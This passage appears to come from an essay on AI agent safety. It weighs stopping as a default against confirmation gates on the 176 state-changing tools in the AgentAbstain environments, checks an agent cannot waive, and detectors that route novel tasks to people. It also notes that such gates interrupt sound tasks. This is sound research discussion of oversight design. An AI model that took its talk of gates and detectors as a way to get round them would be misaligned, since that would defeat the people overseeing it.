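A safe default can stop being safe when the situation changes. When an agent is changing a flight booking, doing nothing is harmless until it cancels the old flight, but harmful after that. To stop safely on a motorway, a self-driving car has to judge gaps in the traffic and find somewhere to pull over, possibly on a road it has never seen. An agent responding to a break-in on a computer network gives the intruder more time if it pauses. In such cases the agent needs enough skill to choose among several risky actions, including stopping.

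Defenders of caution can reply that caution needs a simpler rule than the task does. An assistant needs a lot of knowledge to tell drafts from signed contracts in every folder, but "ask before deleting anything" is one rule that covers them all. Only 176 of the 541 tools in AgentAbstain's simulated environments can change anything. A developer could list those 176 and put them behind a gate that requires confirmation before each use, like the one Huang designed for the phone company's agent. This doesn't depend on the agent recognising that a situation is new. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend giving an agent written conditions for stopping and asking, as one would a junior operator, and enforcing them with checks that the agent can't waive. They also count a justified handover as reliable behaviour, not as a failure.

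This reply is convincing when the dangerous actions are few, easy to recognise and safe to postpone. It is compatible with Slutzky and colleagues' finding that safe behaviour carries over poorly. Their drones had to finish the task safely, and stopping short of a hazard can be much simpler than finding a way round it. But a simple rule causes many interruptions. About half of AgentAbstain's tasks require the agent to change something, and the gate would interrupt all of them, including the sound ones. Developers will want to exempt routine cases such as small payments and internal emails. But an internal email can still reveal a secret, so each exemption requires a judgment about context, which also has to hold in new situations.

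When an assistant generalises better, fewer new tasks need a person, and the detector misses fewer of those that do. Suppose that 150 of the 200 new tasks only recombine familiar parts, and that the assistant handles them as well as its usual work. Only the other 50 then need a person, and a detector that still catches 90% of them will miss five instead of 20.
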